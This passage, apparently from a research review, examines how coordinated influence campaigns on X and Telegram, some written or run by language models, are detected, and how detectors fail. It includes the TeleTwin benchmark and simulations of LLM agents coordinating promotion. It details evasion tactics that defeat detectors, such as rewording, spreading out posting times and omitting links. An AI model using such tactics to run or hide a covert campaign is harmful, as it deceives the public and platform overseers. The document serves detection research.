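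The operation was crude. Half of the coordinated accounts lasted less than two days from first post to last, while the median for other Chinese-language accounts was ten months. The coordinated accounts that sent at least 1,000 mentions (posts addressed to a named user) typically sent about 2,500 of them to nine users.

Very little of the content was political. Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, sorted the texts into categories:

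| Content | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| No recoverable message | 29.9% |
| Everyday topics such as weather and food | 23.6% |
| Offers of money, investments or work | 22.6% |
| Praise and good wishes | 18.3% |
| Sexual or dating offers | 2.5% |
| Political claims | 0.04% |

The model's category labels often differed from those of human coders, but using the coders' labels would barely change the political share. Though small, that share amounts to some 190,000 posts because the accounts made about 495 million.

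The timing of one surge also suggests a commercial motive. On 8 November 2024, X began basing its payments to users on engagement, such as likes and replies, instead of advertising. Three days later a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and two days after that the coordinated accounts surged. Only three of their 207,534 posts contained words about the attack, which suggests they weren't trying to bury news of it. Words about the payment scheme were seven times as common in their posts as in those of other Chinese-language accounts. But Ichikawa and colleagues call this result tentative, because the other accounts also became about seven times as active that day. X may simply have changed which posts it classified as Japanese.

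The study searched for repeated text, so it could find only campaigns that reuse text, and it can't show that most coordination is crude. It also left out accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, including any that tried to influence Japanese politics.

### Known campaigns added to real Telegram data

A language model can give every account its own wording. To find out which signs of coordination remain, researchers need campaigns whose members they know, and platforms rarely supply these. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages dated March to August 2025 from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. The researchers then inserted invented campaigns into their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram.

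Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. To write each one, Qwen2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model, imitated a real channel. It wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional story. The 20 campaigns differed in wording, language, timing and whether they included links. The table shows how well five detectors ranked campaign channels above real ones, again measured by AUC.

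| Signal | Easier campaigns | AUC | Harder campaigns | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link | Posts with a link | 1.00 | Posts without one | No better than guessing |
| Same posting time | All within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Stories with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories | 0.74–0.80 |
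| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vague story | 0.87–0.94 |

Only the comparison of meaning still worked when both wording and timing changed. It uses embeddings, as some near-duplicate checks do, and it also matched English posts with Russian ones. Its perfect score may be slightly inflated, because one model wrote all the cover posts from the same day's headlines, which could have made the campaign channels look alike even without the campaign posts. But the quieter campaigns had the same kind of cover and were much harder to find, so most of the signal must have come from the campaign posts.

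An AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 was of little practical use. For the quiet campaigns, the ten most suspicious channels included at most one campaign channel on average. To catch eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, an analyst would also have to flag about 32 real channels, or 16.6% of them. Only 20% of the flagged channels would belong to the campaign (the PPV), and that share would be lower in a larger collection.

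The detector also wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. In that hardest case, it flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A different detector, which looks for similar wording, wrongly flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war with Iran. Channels that relay the same news agencies look coordinated, so a platform that removed accounts based on these scores could silence one side of a conflict more than the other.

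### When models run all the accounts

TeleTwin has a fully simulated version, in which Qwen ran 100 imitations of real channels. The simulated channels read and forwarded one another's posts, and real posts from official and state media supplied the news. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis placed campaigns there, every detector failed. The detector that compared meaning had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, and to catch 80% of the campaign channels it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

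The main reason was that one model wrote all the ordinary channels, so they were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels were. The campaign channels also posted more cover material than in the first test. The failure is therefore better evidence about the simulation than about Telegram. But if more honest people start writing with the same few chatbots, real posts could also become more alike, which would make campaigns harder to detect.

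TeleTwin's simulated daily volume of posts about the conflicts had a correlation of 0.86 with real volume over three months that the researchers hadn't used to build the simulation. But on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, real volume rose to more than ten times its usual level, while simulated volume only about doubled. A simple classifier could also tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. TeleTwin is therefore a useful source of campaigns with known members, but its simulation of ordinary activity is a poor basis for estimating how many false positives a detector would produce.

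Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether accounts run by language models would coordinate without being told how. They simulated 10 campaign accounts and 40 ordinary ones for 50 rounds. The campaign accounts had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In the first version they knew only this goal, in the second they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third they discussed strategy every five rounds.

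| | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reshares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign accounts' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of ordinary accounts' posts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Overlap in what campaign accounts reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reshares by ordinary accounts per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

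Telling the accounts who their teammates were had nearly as much effect on most measures as letting them discuss strategy. Even accounts given only the goal mostly reshared one another and wrote similar posts. This is encouraging for detection, because coordination can leave traces even when the operator hasn't planned it. But nobody had told the accounts to hide, and they all worked from the same instructions, which would make their posts similar anyway. With three runs of 50 accounts per version, the study shows that such behaviour can arise but doesn't establish how often it would on a real platform.

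### Changes in behaviour

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne et al., 2026) examines how an account's activity changes over time, without using the wording of its posts. The researchers write the account's history as a string of letters, with T for a post, r for a reshare and p for a reply. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, hashtags or images. A program splits the strings into sessions wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour and measures how much each session differs from the next. It then classifies the account by comparing its pattern of changes with those of accounts the researchers have already labelled.

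People's behaviour usually changes moderately between sessions. Bots tend to be either very repetitive or, perhaps because their owners give them a new purpose, erratic. Accounts in the same campaign also change in similar ways.

The researchers tested the method on 32 state campaigns and on a real network of 1,140 Twitter bots that posted text written by ChatGPT. The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and PPV.

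| Signal | 32 state campaigns, average | Network using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in behaviour | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Posting times | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Same hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Same reshared posts | 0.53 | 0.99 |

On the ChatGPT network, two older signals did better than the new one. The model varied what the bots wrote, but the bots still amplified the same posts and were active at different hours from the human accounts. TeleTwin's timing detector failed once posts were spread out, so posting times can help only if the operator leaves a pattern in them. On the state campaigns, tracking changes in behaviour worked best on average, although the older signals did better in several cases.

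These tests were easier than real screening because half of the accounts in each test belonged to a campaign. The average results for state campaigns imply that the method wrongly flags about 11% of ordinary accounts. If only 1% of accounts belonged to a campaign, about one flag in 13 would be correct. The method also learned from other accounts in the same campaign, so it might help investigators expand a list of known accounts. The tests don't show that it can find a campaign nobody has noticed.

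### What hiding costs an operator

Operators can reword posts without giving anything up, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis say. They say the same about spreading posts out and leaving out links, but that is less true. Posting all at once can push a topic into a platform's list of trends, and someone who wants visitors for a website has to link to it. In their test, the only campaigns that largely escaped the comparison of meaning were those that posted their message once a day instead of four times, which cut their output by three quarters.

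Keeping accounts apart may also limit how far a campaign spreads. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, ordinary accounts reshared a campaign post 1.19 times on average when the campaign accounts planned together, but 0.75 times when they didn't know their teammates. An operator who kept accounts from cooperating to avoid suspicion might therefore lose over a third of those reshares. Cooperation hardly changed the number of comments from ordinary accounts.

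Campaigns that are easy to detect don't necessarily reach many people. Most reactions to the coordinated Chinese-language posts on X came from other coordinated accounts. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how 49,331 tweets spread during the 2019 British election, although some of those accounts may have belonged to genuine activists. But in simulations of how posts would spread, several state campaigns were as well placed to spread them as the most central accounts in the network. The simulations estimate potential reach and don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

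### Evidence that only companies hold

AI providers can sometimes see how an operator works. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), one group of accounts asked ChatGPT for posts by invented Americans and Chinese immigrants, and for code to automate logins on several platforms. The accounts also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Analysis of public posts could not have uncovered those reports. Like the company records in the 2017 net neutrality case, the reports help show intent as well as similarity.

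Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. From those reports, OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

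An AI provider still sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different companies' models for different stages of their work. The posts appear on platforms that the provider doesn't control. Those platforms can see accounts and logins but not the prompts behind a post.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing leads. Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes a network that Meta began investigating after a tip from Google and removed before it had built a genuine audience. The network had links to an operation that OpenAI and Microsoft had reported in 2024. Publishers share warnings in a similar way through the STM Integrity Hub, except that the Hub compares every manuscript automatically.

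Meta's reports also show that AI has become a regular part of such cases. The *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (Meta, 2026) includes a Pakistani network that used AI widely, and the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (Meta, 2026) has a separate chapter on AI-enabled influence operations. Not every network is large. *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (Novruz, 2026) describes one with 367 Facebook accounts, a similar number of Instagram accounts, and three pages.

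Readers mostly have to trust the companies' conclusions, because they see selected examples but not the prompts, login records or payment details that could confirm who was responsible. They also can't count the operations the companies missed or the honest users they banned by mistake. OpenAI sometimes states the limits of its evidence. When accounts in one operation posted images that another operation had used, OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection between them.

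Independent checks are especially important when a company has a stake in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China. Some of the related posts on X claimed that ChatGPT user data had been stolen. OpenAI may well be right about who was behind the activity, but it benefits if readers associate criticism of AI companies with foreign propaganda.

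### Old data and uneven access

Much of the academic research still depends on accounts that Twitter identified and released years ago. Silva and colleagues, Ariyarathne and colleagues, and Di Marco and colleagues all used this collection. It was released before Twitter changed its name in 2023, so few, if any, of the campaigns in it had today's language models. It also includes only campaigns that Twitter caught, which makes detectors look more accurate than they are.

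Newer data exist, but access is uneven. Ichikawa and colleagues had nearly two years of posts from X and could check which accounts X had suspended, though not why. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could download public channels through Telegram's official interface, but Telegram publishes nothing about the accounts it removes. Twitter's data linked every retweet only to the original post, so Di Marco and colleagues had to guess from follower lists who had passed it to whom.

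Silva and colleagues say that data on past and current campaigns is extremely difficult to obtain because most platforms lack transparency. To test a detector, researchers need the full histories of removed accounts and a comparable set of ordinary accounts. More threat reports won't meet that need if they contain only conclusions and screenshots. A platform could supply the histories and the comparison set without publishing anyone's login or payment records.
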